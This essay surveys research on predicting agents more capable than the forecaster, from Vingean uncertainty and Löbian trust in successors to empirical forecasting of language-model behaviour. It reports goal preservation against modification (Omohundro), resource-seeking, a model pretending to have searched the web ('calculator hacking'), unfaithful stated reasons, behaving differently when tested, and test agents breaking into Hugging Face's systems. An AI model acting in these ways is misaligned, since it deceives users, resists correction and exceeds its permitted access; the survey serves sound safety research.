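Forecasting the result of an experiment is easier than forecasting an invention, because somebody has already thought of the question. Park and colleagues tested whether their simulated participants would respond to the conditions of five published experiments as the real participants did. Simulations that used only demographic facts exaggerated the effects, and adding the interviews and surveys removed a little under half of the exaggeration. Peng and colleagues note that earlier digital twins reproduced only about half of the effects found in the people they imitated. Human experts aren't reliably better at forecasting research. Most of the experts Peng and colleagues asked to predict how well the digital twins would perform got it wrong.

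Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, attempted the harder task of forecasting scientific discoveries. An earlier team had trained a program on millions of materials science abstracts to learn which words occur in similar contexts. If a material's name appeared in contexts similar to those of a useful property, the program flagged the material as possibly having that property. Sourati and Evans added information from publication records about how scientists were distributed around each topic.

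If nobody has tested whether a certain compound can turn heat into electricity, but several chemists have worked on both the compound and materials that do this, one of them will probably test it soon. A compound that looks just as promising may go untested for decades if nobody who knows about it also knows about the property. Taking into account who knows about both roughly doubled the precision of the forecasts for materials, meaning the share of suggestions that came true, compared with the old method.

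An earlier version, *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences* (2021), explains that the models work by "predicting human predictions and the scientists who will make them". So they forecast partly what is true of materials and partly what people will investigate. Sourati and Evans also run the method in reverse, to find promising ideas that scientists are badly placed to have. This is a striking success for forecasting from regularities, and it means that Neurath's claim about having to anticipate an invention must be read carefully. The program does anticipate the discovery, in the sense that it prints the name of the material next to the property. But it doesn't verify that the suggestion is right, and it can make the suggestion only because both names were already in the literature.

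Many new things are combinations of old ones, so the same approach might get further with the physician than any method so far. Suppose the records contain 1,000 kinds of institution. A program could list all 499,500 pairs and rank them by how many physicians have worked in both kinds. If the physician has spent years in hospices and evenings teaching in a school, "hospice and school" might come near the top of her list, and she might well found something that fits. But a forecaster couldn't tell from the pair what the place would be for. It could be a school for dying children, a hospice that trains nurses, or a place where dying old people teach the young, and the forecaster would have to think of these purposes herself.

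## Predicting an agent more capable than the predictor

The friend who tries to guess what the physician will found is probably about as clever as the physician. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, faced a harder case when he wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. He never wrote that story, and when he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The author has to think of everything such a character does, so the character can't be cleverer than the author.

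A novelist can write a detective cleverer than herself because she can spend a month on a deduction that the detective makes in a minute, and because she knows the solution before she starts. A forecaster doesn't know the solution and rarely has that much time. But some researchers who study advanced AI think she can still predict a good deal about an agent cleverer than herself.

### Losing to a stronger player

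In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the risks of advanced AI, explained how someone can predict the outcome of a more capable agent's actions without predicting every action. Imagine a weak chess player facing Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. If she could predict every move he would make, she could play at least as well as he does by making the moves he would make in her position. (She would need to know more than chess, because she would also have to foresee his mistakes.) Since she plays worse than he does, she can't predict all his moves, but she can predict that he will win.

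She can predict something about the moves too. Kasparov won't let her checkmate him on the next move if he can avoid it, and he is unlikely to give away his queen, though he might for a reason she hasn't seen. She can also give his moves *well-calibrated* probabilities, meaning that moves she rates at 10 percent happen about one time in ten. Calibration alone requires no knowledge of chess. If he has 37 legal moves and she gives each a probability of 1/37, she is perfectly calibrated. A better player would give a higher probability to the move he plays.

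Yudkowsky then imagined a computer that chooses each move at random, with the probabilities the weak player would assign to Kasparov's moves. She is exactly as unsure about the computer's next move as she would be about Kasparov's, but she would easily beat the computer. Suppose she thinks a certain queen sacrifice has a 1 percent chance of being sound, and that Kasparov will play it if and only if it is. She therefore gives him a 1 percent chance of playing it, so the computer plays it 1 percent of the time. If Kasparov plays it, she should conclude that it is sound and that she is about to lose. But the computer chooses at random, so when it plays the move, the chance that the sacrifice is sound is still only 1 percent, and she has probably just won a queen.

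Her state of mind when she faces Kasparov is called *Vingean uncertainty*. As an agent with known goals becomes more capable than the forecaster, she becomes less confident about what it will do and more confident that it will achieve its goals. Yudkowsky pointed out that this is possible only because she can't work out everything that follows from what she knows. If she could follow every line of play to its end, she would already know which moves were good.

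*Belief in Intelligence* (2008), another essay by Yudkowsky, describes what such a forecast requires. In its example, a friend is driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict which way he will turn at any junction, but you can be confident that you will arrive. You need to know that he wants you to catch your flight, plans well enough, and knows the city, but not where you are starting from. By contrast, an astronomer predicting the position of Mars starts from where the planet is now and doesn't need to consider any goal.

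Some readers of the essay found this less remarkable than Yudkowsky did. One compared Kasparov to a pinball, which ends up in the hole at the bottom however it bounces. Another reader answered that someone who knows the chances for each bounce can calculate that the ball will reach the bottom, but the weak player can't work out who will win from the chances for each of Kasparov's moves unless she knows that he is trying to win.

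A better comparison, also from a reader, was with a thermostat. If you set it to 20°C, you can predict tonight's temperature but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The comparison seems right and makes Vingean uncertainty less mysterious. But the temperature prediction can fail, since on an exceptionally cold night the room may be cold even though the heating never stops. Similarly, nobody can be as confident that Kasparov will beat his equal as that he will beat a beginner. To predict the outcome, the forecaster has to know the agent's goal and also that the agent can overcome the obstacles it faces.

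### Surprises that serve an end

Yudkowsky concluded from this that every creative solution obeys at least one law, which is that it has to solve something. He was answering the common view that no law can govern creative acts because a creative person can always break it. Before the internal combustion engine, an engineer would have taken a fire inside a vehicle as a sign that something had gone wrong. The car was a creative surprise because it moved, and nobody would have admired the creativity of someone who just filled a buggy with petrol and blew it up. In Yudkowsky's terms, a creative idea ranks high among the things we want, but we would have been slow to reach it in our own search.

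A surprising creative act is lawful in a sense that noise is not, because it is directed at a goal. A million-to-one accident in a physics laboratory may surprise us just as much, but it serves no purpose.

A forecaster can use this law even if she can't list the possible solutions. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, gives an example. People in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house might have thought of running river water over nearby surfaces. They wouldn't have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they didn't know the facts that make it work. Like the economist whom Koppl and colleagues described, they lacked the variables. But if they had known that a visitor from our century wanted the house cool and had the equipment, they could have predicted that it would soon be cool. The argument from unlistable possibilities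 is therefore much weaker against a forecast of the result than against a forecast of the means, as long as the forecaster understands the goal.

Greater intelligence doesn't always make an agent less predictable. As Arbital notes, a perfect player of noughts and crosses can't beat a person who knows the basic strategy, because people can play that game perfectly too. An agent less capable than we are can also surprise us if it searches options we find hard to think about.

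### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the chess argument into a general proof by contradiction. It defines a *superintelligence* as a system smarter than any person, and runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then she can make the same decisions.
3. So she is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is smarter than any person, so the supposition was false.

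The third step depends on how she makes her predictions. Suppose she has a copy of a chess program that no human can beat and that always plays the same move in the same position. She can predict every move by running the copy on her laptop. With the laptop she can also play as well as the program, as the second step requires, but her own chess has not improved. She could in principle do the program's calculations on paper too, though a single move might take several lifetimes. The proof therefore covers only predictions that she works out by unaided thought, at roughly the system's speed.

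A developer can predict what a program will do by running an exact copy of it in the situation she is wondering about, which nobody can do with a person such as the physician. Her forecast will be reliable only if the original later meets the same circumstances, and she must keep a second superintelligence under control while the copy runs.

The proof also shows only that the person must sometimes fail. Like Lloyd's theorem, it allows for a method that rarely fails. If she has a 95 percent chance of predicting each of a chess program's moves, she will foresee an entire 40-move game only about 13 percent of the time (0.95^40), and the moves she misses may well be the ones that win. She could be an excellent forecaster of the program without being nearly as good at chess. She can also be certain about some moves, for example when the program has only one legal way out of check. Yampolskiy accepts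 that statistical forecasts can do better than guessing and claims only that their accuracy has a limit, which the proof doesn't specify.

Yampolskiy also quotes people who thought Vinge had exaggerated. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it fairly safe to predict that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also suggested that we could predict the long-term future by working out what values the creators of the first superintelligence would have, since the superintelligence would be powerful enough to realize them. Michael Nielsen thought the laws of physics would at least let us exclude some possibilities. Bostrom suggests predicting outcomes from ends, which works only if the ends stay the same.

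Even if we can't predict what an agent will do, we can sometimes prove that it will never do certain things. A programmer can make a chess program check each move against the rules before playing it. She can then prove that it will never play an illegal move, although she can't predict which legal move it will choose. Yampolskiy's conclusion that nobody will ever be able to make AI completely safe therefore doesn't follow from unpredictability. But proving properties that matter more than legality is much harder, and may not be possible.

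### Trusting a successor

An AI system designing a more capable successor is in the weak chess player's position. It can't foresee the successor's decisions in detail, but it has to judge whether they will serve its goals. In *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of safe AI, announced a paper on this problem by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who called it *Vingean reflection*. People often do something similar. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant point out that before you visit a new city, you might plan your driving route but not your individual steps, and trust your future self to work out the rest.

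This trust is hard to justify by logic. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the act will serve its goal, and it is considering whether to switch on a second agent that follows the same rule. The first agent can't check the second agent's proofs because they don't exist yet. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that the first agent therefore has to affirm in advance that all the second agent's judgements will be correct. For every statement P, it has to accept that if the second agent can prove P, then P is true.

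The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a system of the relevant kind can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. An agent that trusts everything its own methods could prove will accept that if "1 = 2" is provable, then 1 = 2. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that 1 = 2. Its reasoning is therefore inconsistent, so it can prove anything, including that every act is safe.

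The agent can avoid this problem by switching on only successors with weaker methods of proof, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff constructed infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify switching on the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* offers a more modest solution, which is to let the second agent look for proofs but not act on them.

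Trusting a successor without justification leads to a different problem, the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose an agent has to press a button eventually, but it doesn't matter when. Today it assumes that its future self will press the button, so it does nothing. It makes the same assumption every day, so it never presses the button.

These difficulties also affect ordinary theories of rational agents. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which much of game theory, computer science and philosophy relies on, become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way. It proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

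Other researchers have replaced proof with probability. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem is no obstacle for an agent that reasons probabilistically. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch results on when agents that maximise expected utility *tile*, meaning that they keep their properties over time. But according to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up that tries to weaken the assumptions, their theorem requires logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Such an agent could work out what its successor would do from the successor's program, so it would hardly need to trust the successor.

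In *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski makes a similar complaint about an earlier approach. Its mathematics let agents look up the result of any computation, including their own, and trust is easy when an agent can foresee everything another will do. He mentions a limited result for more realistic agents, but thinks tiling theorems are a long way from yielding much practical advice. In *Coherent Care*, from February 2026, he was still trying to choose an achievable next theorem.

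In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin suggests letting a system modify itself only if each modification comes with a proof. This is like extending the chess program's legality check to a program that can rewrite itself. It could guarantee some properties without predicting what the system will do, but only properties that someone has stated precisely.

### Two models behind the same behaviour

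A forecaster who can't see how an agent reasons might try to infer it from what the agent does. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how much even an ideal observer could learn in this way. Their observer has as much data as she likes about the agent's decisions in one environment and what came of them, and wants to predict its decisions in another. The basic results assume that:

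- The agent behaves as if it had an internal model of the world, and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to that model.
- The model is right about the effects of the agent's decisions in the environment where the observer watched it. Bellot and colleagues call such an agent *grounded*.
- The observer can measure the utility that the agent is maximising.

In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, so that as many patients as possible recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure. Two in five patients have a particular blood pressure level, and all of them recover on B but only half on A. Among the other three in five, a third recover whichever treatment they get. Doctors now want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which brings their blood pressure to that level. Which treatment will the system choose?

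B seems the obvious answer. But patients whose blood pressure is naturally different may also differ in other ways, and the data don't show how they respond to A or B once the drug has changed it. Bellot and colleagues give two internal models that fit the data equally well:

| Proportion who recover | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| In the original data | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, according to model 1 | 20% | 80% |
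| With the second drug, according to model 2 | 80% | 40% |

A system with model 1 will choose B and a system with model 2 will choose A. More data of the same kind won't reveal which model the system has.

The *preference gap* between two decisions is the expected utility of one minus the expected utility of the other, both calculated with the agent's own model of the new environment. If a recovery counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the gap in favour of B is

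Δ = E(recovery with B and the second drug) − E(recovery with A and the second drug).

The gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in model 1 and 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 in model 2. The system chooses B if the gap is positive and A if it is negative.

The observer can't calculate the gap, but she can put bounds on it. The drug makes no difference to the 40 percent of patients who already have the right blood pressure, and they contribute 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. The system's model might imply that the other 60 percent all recover on B and never on A, or the reverse, so they contribute anything between −0.6 and 0.6. The gap therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8, which is narrower than the range of −1 to 1 she had before seeing any data, but still doesn't rule out either treatment.

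She could rule one out if the drug changed less. Suppose nine patients in ten already had that blood pressure and recovered at the same rates as before. They would contribute 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the gap, and the remaining tenth could change it by at most 0.1. The gap would then be at least 0.35, so the system would choose B.

Watching the system in several environments also tightens the bounds. But if the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, not how, the gap could again be anything from −1 to 1. The bounds are slightly tighter if everyone knows how common each blood pressure is in the new population. When 90 percent of the new patients have the level in question, Bellot and colleagues bound the gap in favour of B between −0.55 and 1.

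Weakening the assumptions in the original example widens the range of the gap, which was between −0.4 and 0.8. If the system's beliefs about its first environment may be slightly wrong, the gap lies between −0.55 and 0.88. The system might also have adopted its own idea of health as its goal. If at least 90 percent of the patients who are healthy by the doctors' measure are also healthy by the system's, the gap lies between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows of no relation between the system's goal and the one she can measure, the range is −1 to 1, and she can learn nothing about which treatment it will choose, even from unlimited data.

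The difficulty of prediction doesn't depend on the system being clever. A superintelligent observer with the same data would do no better, while a developer who could run a copy of the system would only need to tell the copy about the second drug and see which treatment it chose. The observer also can't predict the outcome instead, as the weak chess player does, because even if the observer knows that the system wants patients to recover, the system's model may be wrong about patients it has never treated.

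### If the end changes

Suppose you are 99 percent sure that the friend driving you to the airport can reach wherever he is going, and 90 percent sure that he won't change his mind about where that is. If he won't end up at the airport by accident, the chance that you arrive is 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89 percent. A perfect driver would raise it only to 90 percent. Confidence in the outcome can't exceed confidence in the goal, however capable the agent is, because an agent whose goal changes will use its skill to reach a different outcome.

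A forecaster who knows what the new goal might be can assign a probability to each possibility. If nobody has thought of the new goal yet, she can't list the possibilities. She then can't predict the agent's acts or their result, and being able to predict the result is what made Vingean uncertainty useful. The agent's past behaviour may not help her either, if it served an unrelated goal.

She may still be able to predict some things. Yampolskiy quotes an example in which people who find a giant alien machine can infer that its superconducting cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power is for. Agents with very different final goals are also likely to need some of the same things, such as energy and materials, a tendency called *instrumental convergence*. A forecast that a powerful AI system will try to acquire such things could matter a great deal to someone worried about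 it. But this is still a pattern prediction, like predicting that the physician will need money and a building, and we can't infer from it what either will do with what they acquire.

Yudkowsky considered whether creativity can extend to ends. He thought people can creatively change their immediate aims, for example by growing vegetables instead of driving to the supermarket, but there is nothing creative about deciding to prefer starvation. He accepted that deeper values change too, as when societies that had permitted slavery came to condemn it. But he argued that such a change is interesting only if the new values are better than the old ones by some criterion.

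That may be right, but a forecaster needs to know the criterion beforehand, and it has to be narrow enough to use. Kate's wish to settle on a career, for example, wasn't narrow enough to single out surgery.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch describes creativity as the ability to create new explanations by guessing and then criticising the guesses. He agrees with Popper that we cannot predict the future growth of knowledge, and he thinks we can criticise and improve our values as we do our other ideas. In "Beyond Reward and Punishment" (2019), he argues that a machine that could really think would have to be capable of disobedience. On this view, a truly creative machine could come to reject the ends its makers gave it. Chess is then a misleading example of predicting a more capable agent, because its rules fix what counts as winning.

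Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that a capable agent will usually try to preserve its goals. In his example, someone wants to change a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. The agent can foresee that it would burn books after the change, which is terrible by its present values, so it will resist. The same reasoning applies to most other goals, because an agent judges every option by its current goals, including the option of changing them, and it will usually achieve those goals better if its future self still has them. Bostrom later made a similar argument but allowed exceptions, such as an agent with preferences about what its own goals should be.

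If Omohundro is right, we can forecast the results of the most capable agents furthest ahead, provided we know their goals to begin with. Deutsch's view implies that those forecasts are the least likely to stay accurate.

Omohundro assumes that the agent has a definite goal and can tell which changes would damage it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent may not fully understand its own goals. It may also discover that something it values does not appear in a better theory of the world, which researchers call an *ontological crisis*. Suppose a machine's goal is to protect a certain species of frog, and biologists then find that it is really three. The machine could protect all three, only the rarest, or the forest where they live. Its original goal doesn't determine which of these would preserve the goal and which would change it.

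Even an agent with a clear goal may not know how to preserve it. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between an agent building a successor that shares its goals and keeping its own goals the same. If they are right, the lack of good theorems about trusting a successor is a problem for any agent that learns and changes over a long time.

Deutsch's argument also has a gap, because it supports the claim that a creative machine could revise its ends but not the claim that it will. Most parents can question whether they should care about their children, but very few stop caring. A machine might also be extremely inventive about how to reach its goal and never reconsider the goal itself. Deutsch could deny that such a machine is truly creative, but a forecaster would still have to predict what it will do.

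She can't learn from either argument how often goals change, and tests on current models can measure this only for the systems and conditions tested. The rate matters more the further ahead she looks. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of revising its goal each month, the goal has about an 89 percent chance of lasting a year (0.99^12), but only about a 30 percent chance of lasting ten years (0.99^120).

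## Measured forecasts of what AI systems do

Unlike the physician's friend, a developer who wants to predict what a language model will do can put it in the same situation a thousand times, count what it does, and later compare her forecast with what happens among real users. Since 2024, researchers have tested forecasts made by asking the model, or one like it, what it would do, by running the model and observing what it does, and by extrapolating from records of its past behavior.

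### Asking the model about itself

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model has information about its own behaviour that an outsider with the same records lacks. They might give a model the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount" and ask what the second letter of its next word would be. If the model would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They asked for a letter because the model could give the word itself just by completing the sentence. Other questions were whether the model would give an even number, or choose the option that made more money. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

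At first the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the commonest answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 questions about itself with the right answers, and tested it on kinds of task that had not appeared in the training. They also trained other models on the same facts about the first one. Two of the models compared as follows:

| Model being predicted | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
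|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so the difference can't be due to one of them being more capable. More training didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

Binder and colleagues suggested that the models use *self-simulation*. The model works out internally what it would write, then identifies the second letter of that. This resembles the off-line simulation that Stich and Nichols described in people, except that the simulator and its target are the same system. Self-simulation would also explain some of the failures. When the question was about a long answer, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. A model probably can't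 compose a whole story internally before giving a one-word answer. Models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would change their answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted itself correctly 74.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 76.5 percent.

A rival explanation is that similar models predict each other well and every model is most similar to itself. If GPT-4o predicts Llama by working out what GPT-4o would write, it will be right whenever the two would write the same thing, and a model more like Llama would be right more often. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation with a test of 21 models. It compares what the models reported about strings of text with the probabilities they actually gave those strings, and attributes the agreement to general similarity between models rather than to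 special access.

If the rival explanation is right, the models may still be simulating, but a forecaster could do the same with any sufficiently similar model. Binder and colleagues' other main experiment doesn't settle whether it is right. They changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, and found that it predicted its new behaviour (35.4 percent) better than its old behaviour (21.7 percent). This result also fits the rival explanation, because the changed model is more similar to its new self than to its old one.

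Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, proposed a stricter standard, under which a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. By this standard, a woman who learns that she has a fever by reading a thermometer hasn't introspected, because anyone else could read it just as reliably. They then asked four models to write a sentence and judge whether their own "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is, was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. They judged their own temperature no better than that of other models, and no better than chance. This is a hard test, though, because the setting acts on a model's probabilities after the model has computed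 them.

More recent results conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Both improved a great deal, but each was predicted just as well by the other. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that a model's explanation of its own answer helps an observer predict its behaviour more than another model's explanation does, even when the other model is stronger. The other models came from different families, so similarity might explain some of this too. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on special access mixed.

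Forecasters would learn more if they could ask a model about its aims, as demographers ask people whether they intend to have children. The model would have to report its internal states, not just guess its next word. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) describes an experiment that inserted patterns of activity for particular concepts into several Claude models and asked them whether they noticed an unusual thought. The best models noticed and named the concept about 20 percent of the time under the most favourable conditions.

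Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, then tried a similar experiment on four other models and added trials in which they planted no concept and only worded the prompt to push the model towards one. Even in these trials, the models often reported tampering. They may have detected that something was odd without being able to identify it. Singh and colleagues accept that Binder's models could have been simulating themselves, but a model can simulate its next word without identifying its internal state. So for now a model's report of its aims is weak evidence about what it will do.

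### Running the model on old conversations

A developer can also run the model before releasing it, which is equivalent to running a copy of the physician, but choosing the situations to test is difficult. Developers usually pick prompts that are likely to cause trouble, so the results don't show how often a model will misbehave with ordinary users. Models can also often detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently.

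Researchers at OpenAI tried to get round both problems by using real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method as follows:

1. Take a random sample of users' recent conversations with the previous model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
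3. Search these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another model count how many responses show each kind of misbehaviour. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, count again in the same way in real conversations.

They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Some were forbidden content, such as sexual material, and others were actions, such as deceiving the user about which tools the model had used. They fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the method after the model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

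Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster could get much of that correlation just by knowing which kinds of misbehaviour are common, because some are always much more common than others. A better baseline is a forecast that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this baseline on only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and was no better overall.

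The simulation was more useful when rates changed. Eleven of the rates for GPT-5.4 rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation beat the no-change forecast on eight of them. Across all the releases, it predicted the direction of such changes correctly 84 percent of the time. For forbidden content, Williams and colleagues could compare it with tests on deliberately difficult prompts. The simulation was right 92 percent of the time and the tests 54 percent. This advantage matters because developers mainly need warning of changes.

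The worst miss was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find the cause, they ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release, so that any remaining error had to come from the artificial environment and not from changes in what users asked. Most of the large errors remained. They calculate that with a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, but nobody has yet made a forecast that accurate in advance.

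Calculator hacking was also the only significant new misbehaviour they know of in ChatGPT conversations during the period. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and they report that the search in step 3 would have found it before that model's release. A forecaster who works this way doesn't have to think of the new behaviour herself, because the model produces it and she reads the result, like the scientists who open the safe and read what John will have for breakfast. But this is one case, found in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common.

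A simulation can easily miss rarer behaviour. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10 percent chance of including it. Old conversations also can't show what people will do with abilities that no earlier model had. Koppl and colleagues raised the same difficulty about the uses of the iPad.

Agents that edit files and send requests are harder to simulate because each step depends on what outside systems send back, and letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to foresee. Williams and colleagues had another language model generate the replies, using old transcripts, a copy of the code, and records of how real tools had responded. A third model, asked which of two runs was real, picked the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.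 Without those materials, the figure was 11.6 percent. The test measured how realistic the simulations looked to one model, not how accurate forecasts based on them would be.

### Learning from traces of reasoning

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning often leaves out what influenced the answer. A forecaster who relies on it, as a historian might rely on Disraeli's letters, can therefore be misled. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which models saw examples where the right answer always came first. The models learned to choose the first answer but gave other reasons for their choices.

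Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, therefore trained a forecaster to use the reasoning as data, whether or not it makes sense as an explanation. The forecaster sees one run of a model and predicts two things:

- *Consistency:* how often the model would give the same answer if someone ran it again.
- *Sensitivity:* how much less often it would give that answer if someone removed a certain part of the prompt.

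The correct answers for training came from running the model ten times on each prompt and ten times on each shortened version. If the model gives a particular answer in all ten runs on the full prompt but in only three runs without a certain sentence, that sentence scores 0.7.

They compared the forecaster with two much larger models that simply read the same reasoning. The figures below are rank correlations for forecasts of what a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, would do. A score of 1 means the forecasts put every case in the right order.

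| Forecaster | Sensitivity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.653 | 0.740 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reading | 0.522 | 0.267 |
| GPT-5.4, reading | 0.417 | 0.224 |

Levy and colleagues conclude that the reasoning carries information that ordinary reading misses. Their results support this much better for consistency than for sensitivity. When they hid the reasoning from a forecaster for a second model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, the forecaster's score fell from 0.568 to 0.316 for consistency but only from 0.723 to 0.714 for sensitivity. With only the prompt and the answer, the forecaster could evidently judge almost as well which parts of the prompt mattered.

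The method mixes two of the old approaches, since the forecaster learns regularities from thousands of past runs but starts as a copy of the model it predicts. When Levy and colleagues started from random values instead, the scores fell to 0.534 for sensitivity and 0.477 for consistency. But a network that starts from random values also lacks everything the copy had learned about language, so the drop doesn't show that likeness to the target is what helps. Starting from a different trained model would have been a fairer test.

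Forecasters of this kind also do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of task. Levy and colleagues trained one on factual claims and mathematical problems, then tested it on logic puzzles without further training. Its consistency score was 0.005, no better than guessing. A few hundred steps of training on the puzzles raised the score to 0.438. The models of human choice that Oh and Gobet tested also generalized poorly to unfamiliar experiments.

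### From common behaviour to rare behaviour

Some behaviour is too rare to appear in any test but common enough to appear among billions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to forecast it. Even if a model gives a harmless answer to a request, it usually had some small probability of giving a harmful one. The researchers measure that probability for each request in a test and look at how quickly the highest values rise as the number of requests grows.

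For example, suppose that the worst request in 100 has a 1 in 10^4 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10^3 chance. The exponent has fallen from 4 to 3, or to three-quarters of what it was. The method assumes that it will keep falling in the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. It will then be 2.25 for the worst request in 10,000 and about 1.69 for the worst in 100,000, which is a chance of about 2 percent. (In practice they fit a line to the ten highest values in the test.)

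Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous information to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. They report that 72 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous mistake, and the simpler method made them 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method.

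Extrapolation like this works only if common cases carry information about rare ones, a condition that Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) make explicit in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million has some feature that makes a model comply with requests it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably include none of these, but ten billion prompts in real use will include about a hundred. If the model's behaviour on the other prompts is unrelated to that feature, no forecaster who sees only those prompts can predict how the model will respond to the rare ones. The observer in Bellot and colleagues' medical example had a similar problem.

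This problem has occurred in practice. Schwarzer and Niekum took real prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which varied widely in size.

Their solution is to change the model instead of the forecaster. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small "test" and a large "deployment", measure the error in forecasting the deployment's worst case from the test, and train the model to reduce that error. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3 percent of the prompts were especially effective attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60 and made the model much less likely to reveal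 the password.

A predictable model isn't necessarily safe. When Schwarzer and Niekum left out a safeguard and always split the prompts the same way, the forecasts still improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. They also trained and tested on the same kinds of prompt, so a model could become very predictable on those and remain unpredictable on other kinds.

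A developer may want to see examples of a rare behaviour as well as estimate how often it will occur. The reliable way to get them is to keep running the model until the behaviour turns up. For *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) generated a billion short responses from a small model and used them to check whether methods that need less computation produce realistic examples. In one task, the model swore about once in 18,000 responses when someone asked what "get sandbagged" means. Telling the model to swear takes little computation, but it then tended to swear at the user, whereas most of the real cases were attempts at a definition that included a swear word. Training the model on real examples gave much more realistic results but took millions of runs. None of the methods tested produced faithful examples with little computation, even for behaviour as simple as using a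 particular word.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Xun and colleagues mention the case as a reason to study rare behaviour before release. The break-in alone doesn't show what the agents were after. They may have wanted the answers to the test, or to learn how it was scored.

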